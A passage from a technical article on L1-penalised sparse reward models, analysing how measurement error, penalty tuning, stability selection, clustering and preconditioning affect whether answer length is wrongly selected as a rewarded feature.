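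Noise also makes the irrepresentable sum misleading, because a less reliable rating produces a lower sum, which looks safer. Random error weakens the correlation between the rating and length, so at a reliability of 0.25 the sum is 0.3, half of what it would be with a perfect rating.

Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2012), in *Measurement Error in Lasso*, analyse the problem for linear regression with any number of features. Let $\Sigma_X$ be the covariance matrix of the true features, $\Sigma_U$ that of the errors, and $\Sigma_W=\Sigma_X+\Sigma_U$ that of the measured features. With a penalty that shrinks suitably, the Lasso weights converge to

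$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_X\,w^* ,$$

which gives the formula for $w_{\text{length}}$ above as a special case. They note that this bias can enlarge a weight, shrink it or reverse its sign.

To select the right features with a probability that tends to 1, their theorem requires an irrepresentable condition on the measured features and a "measurement error condition",

$$\Sigma_W^{21}\big(\Sigma_W^{11}\big)^{-1}\Sigma_U^{11}-\Sigma_U^{21}=0 ,$$

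where 1 marks the relevant features and 2 the irrelevant ones. Their theorem also needs the relevant weights to be large enough to survive the bias. They call the new condition "essentially a necessary condition" in large samples, based on an analysis in which the outcome itself has no noise. In the example, the left side is $r(1-\kappa)$, the numerator of length's weight.

This condition is an equality, so even a small error violates it. It still holds if the relevant and irrelevant features are uncorrelated in both their true values and their errors, or if the error covariances are proportional to the true ones. Neither is the case when an exact word count is used alongside a noisy rating that correlates with it. Sørensen and colleagues also show that, with measurement error, a true weight must be larger for them to guarantee that the Lasso will keep it. Noise can therefore lead the model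 to drop a weak quality attribute as well as to include length.

### Estimating and correcting the error

Ratings of single answers can seem more reliable than the pair differences used in the fit. If ratings of single answers have reliability $\kappa_1$ and the true qualities of the two answers in a pair have correlation $c$, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{\kappa_1(1-c)}{1-\kappa_1c} .$$

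If each rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the true qualities of the two answers correlate at 0.8, the difference between the ratings has a reliability of only about 0.44. Subtracting one rating from the other removes most of the quality that the two answers share, but their independent errors add up. Word counts are exact, so the difference between them has no measurement error.

Averaging more ratings helps. If $J$ ratings have independent errors, their average has reliability $J\kappa/(1+(J-1)\kappa)$. With $\kappa=0.25$ and $r=0.6$, averaging two ratings gives a reliability of 0.40, just enough for quality to enter the model before length. Averaging eight gives 0.73, but length still gets an unpenalised weight of 0.22.

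The fit can also correct for the error directly. In *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data*, Loh and Wainwright (2012) subtract the error covariance from the measured features' second-moment matrix before fitting. In the example, the unscaled rating has variance 4, of which 3 is error. Subtracting the error leaves the true variance of 1, and the unpenalised fit then gives quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.

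With more features than observations, the subtraction can leave a matrix with negative eigenvalues, in which case the loss has no minimum. Loh and Wainwright cap the sum of the absolute weights and prove that, under suitable conditions, a simple gradient method gets close to the best solution within the cap. Sørensen and colleagues prove that this corrected Lasso selects the right features under nearly the same condition as the ordinary Lasso with perfect measurements. In their simulations and a test on gene-expression data, the corrected Lasso selected fewer irrelevant features than the ordinary Lasso and about as many relevant ones.

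A Bradley–Terry reward model uses logistic loss, so subtracting the error covariance is not enough to correct for measurement error. Sørensen and colleagues instead use a conditional score, which adjusts each observation's features according to its label, the current weights and the error covariance. They did not test it on preference data.

Both corrections need the error covariance. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* observes that most researchers don't correct for error, partly because this information is often unavailable. A wrong guess can badly distort the fitted weights. If the rating's true reliability is 0.25 and the developer assumes 0.40, the corrected fit still gives length a weight of 0.29. If the developer assumes 0.20, the weight becomes −0.27, and the model penalises long answers. The developer can estimate the reliability by having two raters score each answer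 independently, because the correlation between the two raters' pair differences equals the reliability. But if both raters overrate long answers, their shared error raises the correlation and the estimate is too high.

Raters who overrate long answers also make the selected weights harder to interpret. Suppose the rating is $m=q+b\,\ell+u$, where $\ell$ is length and $b$ is how much raters inflate their ratings for it. The fit can offset the inflation by reducing the weight on length. With $b=1$ in the example, that weight falls from 0.495 to 0.32, but padding still raises the score by 0.495 because the rest of the reward for length comes through the rating. With enough inflation, the weight on length would be exactly zero and padding would still raise the score by the same amount. A developer who reads only the list of weights would conclude that length doesn't affect the score.

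### When annotators reward length itself

The calculations so far assume that annotators care only about quality. If they also like long answers for their own sake, their score differences are $q+b\,\ell$ plus random error, and a model fitted with perfect measurements of quality gives length the weight $b$. Length then belongs in a model of the labels but not in the reward.

The labels alone can't show whether length's weight comes from noisy measurement or from annotators' taste. Suppose that in one population annotators care only about true quality, which the developer's rating measures with reliability 0.25. In a second population, the rating captures everything that counts as quality, but annotators' scores equal 0.495 times length plus 0.352 times the rating, plus random error. If all the variables are normal and the variance of the random error is 0.53 larger in the second population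 than in the first, the two populations have exactly the same joint distribution of length, ratings and scores. Any selection method therefore behaves identically in both, even though length is evidence of quality in the first and a bias in the second.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, find a similar limit in a more general model, where hidden variables behind the text determine people's preferences. They prove that a developer can recover the non-spurious variables in two situations, both of which require more information than a single set of pooled labels.

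When the developer has a surrogate for the surface factor, such as measured length, the method recovers the hidden variables that are statistically independent of the surrogate. This is a poor fit for the kettle example. Completeness is correlated with length, so the method would treat it as spurious and discard it.

The other is when annotators differ. Each annotator's reward is linear in some subset of the hidden variables, and the method recovers the variables that all annotators share. This works only if every annotator responds to all the non-spurious variables and no surface factor influences everyone. Ng and colleagues point out that a surface factor everyone considers would be "indistinguishable from a true causal one". The method also requires as many linearly independent sets of annotator weights as there are hidden variables. Their experiments test only the version with a surrogate.

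A developer with named features could apply the second idea by fitting separate weights for each annotator. If some annotators reward length much more than others, taste probably explains part of the weight on length. But similar weights would not show that length is legitimate, because length could be a proxy for an unmeasured attribute that every annotator values. The human judgements of rewritten pairs described earlier are a more direct test.

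### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Moya and colleagues attribute the weight on a surface feature to two sources, which they call mean spurious bias and causal–spurious correlation leakage. They analyse Direct Preference Optimization, but an appendix shows that fitting a linear reward model is a special case. Take one quality feature and one surface feature, each scaled so that its pair difference has a root mean square of 1, with correlation $\rho$. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be their average chosen-minus-rejected differences. For small score gaps, the unpenalised weight on the surface feature is

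$$w_s=\underbrace{\frac{2\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{mean bias}}-\underbrace{\frac{2\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{leakage}} .$$

If chosen answers are better and longer on average, and length correlates positively with quality, leakage, despite its name, reduces the weight on length. If the correlation is the same but chosen answers are better but not longer on average, the formula gives length a negative weight, because their higher quality alone would have made them longer.

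To prove the theorem described earlier, that $w_s$ is "generically" non-zero, Moya and colleagues treat exact cancellation of the two terms as a measure-zero exception among all possible combinations of averages and correlations. That is correct if the averages and correlations can vary independently, but a model of how people choose makes them depend on each other.

Suppose choices follow a Bradley–Terry model that depends only on quality, with weight $w_c$, and the developer measures quality exactly. Put the two answers in random order and let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be the feature differences. For small score gaps, people choose the first answer with probability $P\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac14w_cd_c$. The chosen-minus-rejected difference in length is $d_s$ if the first answer wins and $-d_s$ if it loses, so its average is

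$$\mu_s=\mathbb E\big[(2P-1)\,d_s\big]\approx\tfrac12w_c\,\mathbb E[d_cd_s]=\tfrac12\rho\,w_c .$$

The same calculation for quality gives $\mu_c\approx\tfrac12w_c$. Substituting both into the formula gives

$$w_s=\frac{\rho\,w_c-\rho\,w_c}{1-\rho^2}=0 .$$

With many features, the averages are $\mu=\tfrac12\Sigma w^*$, where $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the pair differences, so the linearised solution $2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ equals $w^*$. Minimising the expected logistic loss still gives $w^*$ when score gaps are large. The theorem's exception is therefore the standard assumption behind reward modelling, combined with complete and exact measurement of quality.

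Measurement error breaks the cancellation. With $w_c=1$, the average gap in length is still $\tfrac12r$, but the gap in the scaled rating falls to $\tfrac12\sqrt\kappa$ and its correlation with length falls to $r\sqrt\kappa$. Substituting these values gives

$$w_s=\frac{r-r\kappa}{1-\kappa r^2} ,$$

which is the weight from the reliability example.

### Deployment error that more data does not remove

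A non-zero weight on length does the most damage when the relation between length and preference changes. Moya and colleagues write $P$ for the training data and $Q$ for the data at deployment. If only the surface feature's average gap changes, the average log-likelihood of the preferred choices changes by about

$$\tfrac12\,w_s\big(\mu_s^{Q}-\mu_s^{P}\big) .$$

They then bound how far the trained model falls short of the best model for deployment. The bound has an estimation term and a shift term. Apart from a small bias due to regularisation, the estimation term is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for deployment, and doesn't depend on $n$.

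In the reliability example, the unpenalised score correlates at 0.69 with true quality in the training data, while the rating alone correlates at 0.50. If length and quality become uncorrelated at deployment, the score's correlation with quality falls to 0.29, and the rating's stays at 0.50. If the correlation between length and quality reverses to −0.6, the score's correlation with quality falls to −0.24. More comparisons from the original source would only make the estimate of the 0.495 weight on length more precise.

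In a summary for general readers, Moya and colleagues say that more training data does not fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes. Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equal quality. When the two terms cancel, however, an unpenalised fit gives length a nonzero weight only because of sampling error, which more data reduces.

### Why the models in their experiments used surface features

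The experiments by Moya and colleagues test more than one mechanism. In their basic description of the linear data, labels depend on the differences in all features, including surface features. One of their three training tests follows this design with independent features, so any weight the reward model puts on surface features comes from biased labels. Another test draws the feature differences directly, with arbitrary averages and correlations, and doesn't model an annotator.

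The third test comes closest to the case where the terms cancel. Quality and surface features are correlated, and the simulated annotator responds only to quality. Over 30 runs with 10,000 pairs each, the surface weights rose early in training, then drifted down, and ended above the values the small-gap formula predicts. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score gaps that had grown too large for the approximation. The rise and fall also fits the cancellation, because the first training steps give weight to any feature with an average gap, and later steps remove that weight as the model learns about quality. Sampling error would keep the measured size of the surface weights above zero even after complete training.

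The deployment experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. The listed settings generate labels from the quality features alone and give the surface features a correlation of 0.75. When that correlation changed sign, accuracy levelled off just below chance, even with up to 50,000 training pairs. If the surface features were related to the labels only through fully measured quality, their weight should have shrunk and the reversal should have mattered little. The experiment capped the size of the weights, which could leave some weight on surface features, but probably not enough to push accuracy below chance. Perhaps the surface features carried information about the labels that the quality features did not.

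The neural-network experiment is a case of measurement error. A hidden quality variable determines the labels, and each of the ten quality features equals that variable plus noise with the same variance as the variable itself, which gives each feature a reliability of 0.5. One surface feature tracks the hidden variable with far less noise. The network relied on surface features, and its accuracy was about 25% when their correlation with quality was reversed. Accuracy stayed low as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

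The hotel experiment described earlier has a similar imbalance. In training, the surface attributes follow the hotel's true value almost exactly, while the language model has to work out that value from a written description and the user's needs. The description contains all the relevant facts, but the surface attributes are probably easier to use.

The last example is a very small reward-learning problem in which a surface feature and a quality feature always change by the same amount. The comparisons therefore determine only the sum of their weights. An L1 penalty doesn't favor either feature, because the penalty is the same whether all the weight goes to quality, all of it goes to the surface feature, or each gets some. Repeating the same comparisons doesn't separate the features either. The developer needs pairs in which one feature changes without the other.

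## Setting the penalty and testing the selection on subsamples

The examples so far took the penalty as given, but a developer has to choose it, usually by cross-validation. The developer splits the preference pairs into ten parts, fits the model on nine of them at many penalties, checks its predictions on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The developer then chooses the penalty with the lowest average error.

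That penalty tends to keep too many features. Stability selection refits the model on many random halves of the data and keeps only the features that most of the fits select. This removes features selected by chance. But length is usually selected because it correlates with quality, and that correlation is present in every half. Most of the evidence below comes from simulations and biological data, not preference data. It carries over to sparse reward models only because they are also fitted by L1-penalised regression on fixed features.

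### Why cross-validation keeps extra features

A penalty has two opposite effects on prediction error. It shrinks the weights on relevant features, which adds error, and it stops irrelevant features from fitting noise, which removes error. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated features, 10 of them relevant with large weights, and measure $\lambda$ in standard errors of an unpenalised weight. With squared loss, each relevant feature contributes an error of $1+\lambda^2$. Each irrelevant feature contributes

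$$\mathbb E\big[\max(|Z|-\lambda,\,0)^2\big],$$

where $Z$ is standard normal. The total is lowest at $\lambda\approx1.14$. At that penalty the fit keeps all 10 relevant features, but about 23 of the 90 irrelevant ones also get a weight by chance. At $\lambda=3$ it keeps only 0.24 irrelevant features on average, but the prediction error is three times as large.

More comparisons shrink the standard error, but the best penalty stays at 1.14 standard errors, so the 23 irrelevant features remain. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out in their work on high-dimensional graphs that, at the penalty that predicts best, which cross-validation estimates, the probability of including irrelevant features doesn't fall to zero as the sample grows, even when the number of features stays fixed. *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012) proves, under certain assumptions, that tuning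 the Lasso by leave-one-out cross-validation gives good predictions in large samples. It doesn't settle whether the tuned Lasso finds the right features, and it reports that the tuned models tend to be too large in practice.

Noisy quality ratings give cross-validation a further reason to keep length, because length then improves predictions on held-out pairs too.

*Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) compares the cross-validated penalty with three stricter rules. The one-standard-error rule raises the penalty until the cross-validated error is one standard error above its lowest value. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, adds $\log n$ for each selected feature, and the version of the extended BIC used there adds a further $2\log p$, where $p$ is the number of candidates. For a reward model with logistic loss, these terms would be added to $2nL(w)$. With 3,200 comparisons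 and 2,048 candidates, an extra feature would have to lower $2nL(w)$ by about 8 under BIC and by about 23 under the extended BIC.

These rules only choose among the models that the Lasso produces as the penalty falls. In the three-attribute example with correlations of 0.4, every non-empty model it produces includes length, so no rule for choosing the penalty can select the right model.

### False selections among unrelated features

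The Lasso can fail at every penalty even when the features are independent. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, show that relevant and irrelevant features are always interspersed along the path when the relevant ones make up a fixed fraction of all the features, however small. They attribute this to shrinkage noise and extend the explanation to L1-penalised logistic regression.

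The irrepresentable condition shows how this noise arises. Shrinking $k$ relevant weights leaves part of each one's contribution unexplained, and an unrelated feature can match some of that remainder by chance. For independent features the irrepresentable sum is zero in the population. Computed from $n$ observations, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

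if the features are normal. With 100 relevant coordinates out of 2,048 and 800 comparisons, this is 0.38. About 0.8% of the irrelevant coordinates, or 16 of them, then have a sum above 1 in absolute value, so no penalty can keep the 100 relevant coordinates and exclude all the others. This happens even if annotators make no errors. With 3,200 comparisons the standard deviation is 0.18, and a sum above 1 is extremely unlikely.

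Shrinkage noise is therefore a problem mainly when there are many relevant features relative to the number of comparisons. A developer who keeps only the first few features to enter the model may still keep irrelevant ones. In *When Does the First Spurious Variable Get Selected by Sequential Regression Procedures?*, Su (2017) finds that at certain levels of sparsity the first irrelevant feature enters unexpectedly early, in the Lasso and in two other methods that add features one at a time.

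### What the adaptive Lasso and the elastic net change

The adaptive Lasso raises the penalty on features with small weights in a preliminary fit, so it can strengthen a bias toward length already present in that fit. In the noisy-rating example with reliability 0.25, dividing each feature's penalty by its unpenalised weight would make the rating's penalty 40% larger than length's.

The adaptive Lasso also needs its own form of cross-validation. If the preliminary weights are computed from all the pairs, the held-out pairs influence the fit they are supposed to test. *On the use of cross-validation for the calibration of the adaptive lasso* (2020) found in simulations that this scheme generally chooses penalties that are too small and so selects too many irrelevant features. A corrected scheme selected fewer irrelevant features and usually recovered the relevant set much better overall, though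 it missed somewhat more relevant features.

The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty and tends to give correlated features similar weights. This helps when several correlated features all measure quality, but it can also give weight to length. Suppose completeness alone drives preferences, with a weight of 1, and its correlation with length is 0.95. With squared loss and $\lambda=0.1$, the Lasso gives completeness a weight of 0.9 and length a weight of zero. Adding $\tfrac12\times0.1\times w^2$ for each feature changes the weights to 0.59 and 0.26.

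Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *High-dimensional regression in practice*, compared these methods in 2,394 simulated scenarios, all with more features than observations. They measured precision, the share of selected features that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant features that are selected. With independent features, the Lasso, adaptive Lasso and a version of the elastic net, all tuned by cross-validation, never exceeded a precision of 0.55, so at least 45% of the features they selected were irrelevant. The elastic net was most useful when correlated groups contained several relevant features. In one difficult case with five relevant features per group, its recall was 0.15 higher than the Lasso's, with nearly the same precision (0.17 against 0.18). Stability selection usually had the highest precision and the lowest recall, except when the signal was weak.

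### How stability selection works

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed stability selection as an addition to any selection method. The steps below follow the version in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (Hofner, Boccuto and Göker, 2018), but use an L1-penalised fit instead of its boosting algorithm.

1. Draw half of the preference pairs at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the model to that half, lowering the penalty until $q$ features have entered.
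3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. For each feature, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of fits that selected it.
5. Keep every feature whose frequency reaches a threshold $t$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The theory assumes independent observations, so if a dataset has several pairs for each prompt, the developer should put all the pairs for a prompt in the same half. Otherwise, near-copies in both halves would make chance patterns look stable. The features also have to stay the same across fits. Retraining a whole network on each half would change what its coordinates represent, so the method suits frozen features or attributes defined by hand.

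Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate the benefit with 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict how fast it produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the other 4,082 were noise. The Lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. Stability selection also did well in most of their simulations, including some with L1-penalised logistic regression, which has the same loss as a sparse reward model. It gave no advantage when the features were independent.

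### The bound on false selections

The method comes with a bound on $V$, the number of irrelevant features it keeps:

$$\mathbb E(V)\;\le\;\frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p},$$

where $p$ is the number of candidates. For 2,048 hidden coordinates, 50 selections per half and a threshold of 0.9, it gives $2500/(0.8\times2048)\approx1.5$ expected false selections. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises this to 6.1. If each fit selected 154 coordinates, the number that Yao and colleagues' model kept with 3,200 comparisons, the bound at 0.9 would be 14.5.

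The bound assumes that the fit distinguishes relevant from irrelevant features at least as well as random guessing. It also assumes exchangeability, which in practice means that every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected. Together, these assumptions imply that a fit on one half selects a given irrelevant feature with probability at most $q/p$, which is 0.024 in the example.

Fits on two halves of the data that share no pairs are independent, so the probability that both select the feature is at most $(q/p)^2\approx0.0006$. If the feature's overall selection frequency is at least $t$, both fits select it in at least a fraction $2t-1$ of such splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most $(q/p)^2/(2t-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant features gives the bound.

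Hofner and colleagues recommend first choosing the acceptable number of false selections, and preferably the threshold too, then solving for $q$. To expect at most one false selection among 2,048 candidates at a threshold of 0.9, a developer would set $q=40$. They add that $q$ must be large enough to include all the relevant features.

This is difficult with a short list of named attributes. With ten candidates, four selections per half and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is two false selections, which is a weak guarantee when the method can keep at most four features. The bound is most useful for long lists, such as hidden coordinates or autoencoder features.

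Shah and Samworth (2018), in *Variable selection with error control*, drop both assumptions. They split the data at random into two halves and fit the model to each. Their bound holds even with a single split, but it covers only features with a low probability of being selected in one half. If the cutoff for "low" is the average probability, $q/p$, the method again keeps at most $q^2/((2t-1)p)$ such features in expectation.

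They also prove tighter bounds under assumptions about the share of complementary pairs in which both fits select a given feature. If the distribution of this share has a single peak for each low-probability feature, the bound in the $q=50$ example falls from 1.5 to about 0.53 with 50 complementary pairs.

### Why length passes the test

Length violates the exchangeability assumption because it correlates with quality, and most other irrelevant features do not. Shah and Samworth's bound doesn't need that assumption, but it doesn't cover length if the fits select length more often than the average feature.

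In the three-attribute example, splitting the 3,200 comparisons gives 1,600 in each half. The irrepresentable sum for length is 1.2, with a standard error in each half of about 0.03 if the features are jointly normal, so the sum will almost never fall below 1. Length is also the first feature to enter in nearly every half, so its selection frequency is close to 100% and no threshold removes it. The developer may then trust the model more, because length has passed a test designed to catch false selections.

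Hofner and colleagues discuss "special" irrelevant features, which correlate more strongly with the relevant features than other irrelevant ones do. They argue that such a feature is hard to regard as noise if a fit selects it more often than average. That is reasonable for a biologist looking for genes to study further, but in a reward model, length is a surface feature no matter how reliably it predicts preferences.

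Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the number of false selections stayed close to the target on two real sets of biological features, although exchangeability probably failed there. But they chose the relevant features at random and simulated the outcomes from them, so their tests were unlikely to include a feature like length, which correlates with most of the relevant ones.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues included closer cases, which used real gene measurements with one relevant gene in each group of correlated genes. In one of these cases, stability selection lost most of the precision advantage it had with independent features.

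### What randomised penalties add

If length correlates with quality in every half of the data, resampling won't remove the correlation. A developer can remove it from the features first, or vary the penalties as well as the data. The randomised Lasso of Meinshausen and Bühlmann does the latter by multiplying each feature's penalty by a random factor in every fit.

In the three-attribute example, let each factor be 1 or 2.5 with equal probability. Write $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ for the factors on the attributes and $m_\ell$ for the factor on length. If length is out of the model, attribute $j$ loses $m_j\lambda$ of its weight, so length stays out as long as

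$$0.4\,(m_1+m_2+m_3)\le m_\ell .$$

The left side is always at least 1.2, so length enters whenever its factor is 1. When its factor is 2.5, whether it enters depends on how many other attributes also have a factor of 2.5.

| Attributes with factor 2.5 | Probability | Left side | Length when its own factor is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1.2 | Out |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1.8 | Out |
| 2 | 3/8 | 2.4 | Out |
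| 3 | 1/8 | 3.0 | In |

Length therefore stays out with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac78=\tfrac7{16}$ and enters with probability $\tfrac9{16}$, or about 56%. If the base penalty is below about 0.25, all three attributes enter every time. A threshold of 0.6 then keeps the attributes and removes length, which the ordinary Lasso could not do at any penalty.

The margin is small. Over 100 random fits, length's frequency has a standard error of 5 points, so it would reach 60% by chance in about one run in four. A threshold of 80% would almost always remove length and still keep all the attributes, which have a frequency of 100%. Increasing the larger factor doesn't help, because length always enters when its own factor is 1. Reducing the larger factor to 1.5 would raise length's frequency to 75%.

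The method is also safer when the penalty is too high. At a penalty of 0.9, ordinary stability selection keeps only length. With random factors, length's selection frequency falls to 50% and each attribute's is 25%, so a threshold of 60% keeps nothing. A developer will notice an empty model more easily than one that rewards only length.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report similar behaviour in a simulation with 200 observations and 200 features, two of which were relevant. A third feature was correlated with both. When those correlations exceeded 0.5, the ordinary Lasso always included the third feature. With random factors, it selected the two relevant features almost every time and the third much less often. In the vitamin data, with random factors, all six unshuffled genes stood out before any shuffled one.

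Their proof that random penalties can restore correct selection applies to linear regression. It requires that no small group of features be too close to collinear, and its guarantee of finding relevant features covers only those whose weights are large compared with the penalty. In practice, they recommend random factors with a maximum between 1.25 and 5, combined with random halves of the data. Larger factors exclude irrelevant features more often but can make the rescaled features harder to tell apart.

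### Why random factors don't fix noisy ratings

Random factors work in the three-attribute example because length has a true weight of zero and enters only to make up for shrinkage. If the quality rating is noisy, length has a positive weight even without a penalty. In the example with reliability 0.25, the weights approach 0.495 for length and 0.352 for the rating as the base penalty goes to zero. When the base penalty is small enough, both features enter every fit, whatever their factors.

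A larger base penalty doesn't help either. When all weights are zero, the slope is 0.6 for length and 0.5 for the rating. If the rating enters with one pair of factors, length enters when the two factors are swapped, because its slope is steeper. The two arrangements are equally likely, so length is selected at least as often as the rating at every penalty, and any threshold that removes length also removes the rating.

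Werner (2022), in *Loss-guided Stability Selection*, warns that in noisy data a method may select relevant features in only a small share of the fits, sometimes less often than irrelevant ones. Strict control of false selections can then leave a model with no features. To avoid this, Werner proposes choosing the threshold, or the number of features, by prediction error on separate validation data. For a reward model, this would bring back the problem with cross-validation, because length also helps to predict preferences in the validation data.

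### When duplicate features split the vote

Stability selection can also drop quality features that a single Lasso fit would have kept. Faletto and Bien (*Cluster Stability Selection*, 2022) simulated 200 observations of 100 features. A hidden variable had the largest effect on the outcome, and ten of the features were proxies for it, each with a correlation of 0.9. Ten others had weaker effects of their own, and the remaining 80 were noise.

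Any one of the ten proxies would have been the best single feature for prediction. But once the Lasso has selected one, the others add little, and which one it selects first varies between halves of the data. The selections were therefore spread across the proxies, and each was selected less often than many weaker features. Over 1,000 simulations, stability selection predicted worse than the plain Lasso at most model sizes because it tended to leave out all ten.

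Faletto and Bien prove this for a small case with two almost noiseless proxies and one weaker feature, where each fit stops after selecting two features. As the sample grows, the weaker feature's selection frequency tends to 1 and each proxy's tends to ½. At a threshold of 0.6, the method would therefore keep the weaker feature and drop both proxies, although the proxies carry the stronger signal.

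A similar split could occur in a reward model if a sparse autoencoder represents completeness with ten near-duplicate features but length with only one. Suppose each fit selects length and one of the ten duplicates. Length is then selected in 100% of fits and each duplicate in about 10%, so stability selection at any usual threshold keeps only length. A single Lasso fit would also have kept one completeness feature. Real frequencies would probably be less extreme, since the Lasso often selects more than one noisy duplicate. Randomising the penalties makes little difference here, because the Lasso usually replaces a duplicate that has a large penalty with one that has a small penalty.

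### Selecting clusters of features

As a remedy, Faletto and Bien propose cluster stability selection, which counts how often groups of features are selected instead of single features. The developer first divides the features into clusters, based on either knowledge of what they measure or their correlations. A cluster's frequency is the share of fits that select at least one of its members. In the example, the completeness cluster would have a frequency of 100%, even though each member's is only 10%.

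The method then replaces each selected cluster with a weighted average of its members. Faletto and Bien suggest weighting the members in proportion to their selection frequencies, weighting them equally, or using only the most frequently selected member. If the members differ only in random error, the best weights are inversely proportional to their error variances. Weighting by frequency can approximate these weights, because the Lasso tends to select the less noisy members. Frequency weighting predicted best in a simulation where five proxies had correlations of 0.9 with the hidden variable and ten had correlations of 0.5. It also best predicted a small plant's flowering time from 1,000 genetic markers.

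Averaging several features, like averaging repeated ratings, also reduces the weight on length that comes from noisy measurement. Suppose true quality has a correlation of 0.6 with length and 0.9 with each of ten completeness features. If the features' errors are independent, using their average instead of a single feature cuts length's unpenalised weight from 0.16 to 0.02. But autoencoder features computed from the same hidden state probably share some errors, in which case averaging helps less.

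The method assumes that all members of a cluster measure the same thing, but correlations can't establish that length measures completeness. For the plant data, Faletto and Bien joined two clusters whenever any member of one had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with any member of the other. Under that rule, length joins the completeness cluster if its absolute correlation with just one of the ten duplicates is above 0.5.

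Suppose that happens, and the selection frequencies are again 100% for length and 10% for each duplicate. Weighting the cluster's members by frequency then gives length half of the total weight, and keeping only the most frequent member removes everything except length. Equal weights reduce length's share to one eleventh, but padding still raises the score. In all three cases the cluster has a frequency of 100%, and a developer who has labelled it "completeness" may not notice that it includes length.

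If the features are labelled, the developer can put length in its own cluster. Length then competes with the quality clusters for selection, but it still passes the threshold if the irrepresentable condition fails or the quality measurements are too noisy. If the features are unlabelled, the developer must first find out which ones respond to length, for example by computing them on pairs of answers rewritten to differ only in length.

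## Removing the correlation from features or scores

Stability selection keeps length as a feature because length correlates with quality in every half of the data. A developer can remove this correlation by transforming the features before the L1 fit, so that length no longer overlaps with the quality attributes, or can correct a reward model's scores so that they no longer correlate with length. Weighting the preference pairs can have a similar effect. The feature transformations come from general statistics and the score corrections from dense neural reward models, so applying either to a sparse reward model takes some extrapolation.

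### Preconditioning

Jia and Rohe (2012), in *Preconditioning to Comply with the Irrepresentable Condition*, change the data and leave the penalty alone. Take squared loss again, with the pair differences as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the annotators' score differences in a vector $y$. The singular value decomposition writes $X=UDV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the singular values. A small singular value belongs to a combination of features that hardly varies, such as the difference between two near-duplicates. The method multiplies both $X$ and $y$ by

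$$F=UD^{-1}U^\top ,$$

which sets every singular value of the features to 1, and then runs the Lasso on $FX$ and $Fy$.

If there are at least as many pairs as features, and no feature is an exact combination of the others, the columns of $FX$ are orthogonal. Every irrepresentable sum is then zero. The Lasso thresholds each weight separately, and the weights it thresholds are

$$(FX)^\top Fy=VD^{-1}U^\top y=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

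the ordinary least-squares weights. So in this case preconditioning amounts to fitting without a penalty and soft-thresholding the result. In the three-attribute example the unpenalised weights are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and length stays out at every penalty. Jia and Rohe draw a similar case, with two relevant features that each have a correlation of 0.6 with an irrelevant third. Even with 10,000 observations and very little noise, the Lasso picked the wrong model, while the preconditioned Lasso picked the right one.

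Preconditioning adds noise, because dividing by small singular values also magnifies the annotators' errors. If the other features explain a share $v$ of length's variance, the variance of length's weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-v)$. This factor is 1.9 in the three-attribute example and about 10 when completeness and length correlate at 0.95. The ordinary Lasso can still need more pairs than the preconditioned one. At a correlation of 0.95, it needed about 39 times as many pairs to exclude length as to exclude an uncorrelated feature, and with three attributes at a correlation of 0.3 it needed 73 times as many. With preconditioning, these ratios are about 10 and 1.4.

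The noise becomes severe when the number of features approaches the number of pairs. For independent normal features, the variance of each least-squares weight grows by a factor of about $n/(n-p-1)$, which is 2.8 for 3,200 pairs and 2,048 features but 41 for 2,100 pairs. Jia and Rohe saw the same problem in simulations with 250 observations, 20 relevant features and between 32 and 32,768 candidates, where preconditioning did poorly with about 250 candidates. With far more candidates than observations, preconditioning can't make the columns orthogonal, but it still reduced their correlations and helped a great deal. With 32,768 candidates and correlations of 0.5 or 0.85 between features, two or three of the first ten features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at least eight for the Lasso and three other methods.

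A reward model's preference labels have only two values, and multiplying them by $F$ produces values that logistic loss can't use. A developer could instead fit the Bradley–Terry model without a penalty and threshold its weights. But with fewer than about two comparisons per feature, some set of weights almost always reproduces every label, so the unpenalised weights grow without limit. This approach therefore suits a few dozen named attributes better than thousands of hidden coordinates.

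Noisy quality ratings are the other obstacle. In the example with reliability 0.25, the unpenalised weights are 0.495 for length and 0.352 for the rating, so thresholding removes the rating first.

### Factor adjustment

Sometimes one hidden cause moves many features together. If a strong chatbot wrote one answer in each pair and a weak chatbot the other, the strong one's answers may be longer, better formatted, more complete and more accurate all at once. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* is designed for data like this. It writes the features as

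$$x=Bf+u ,$$

where $f$ holds a few common factors, $B$ records how strongly each feature responds to them, and $u$ is the part of each feature that the factors leave over. The procedure estimates the factors by principal components and subtracts their contribution from every feature. It then fits an L1-penalised model to the leftovers, adding the factors themselves as unpenalised features.

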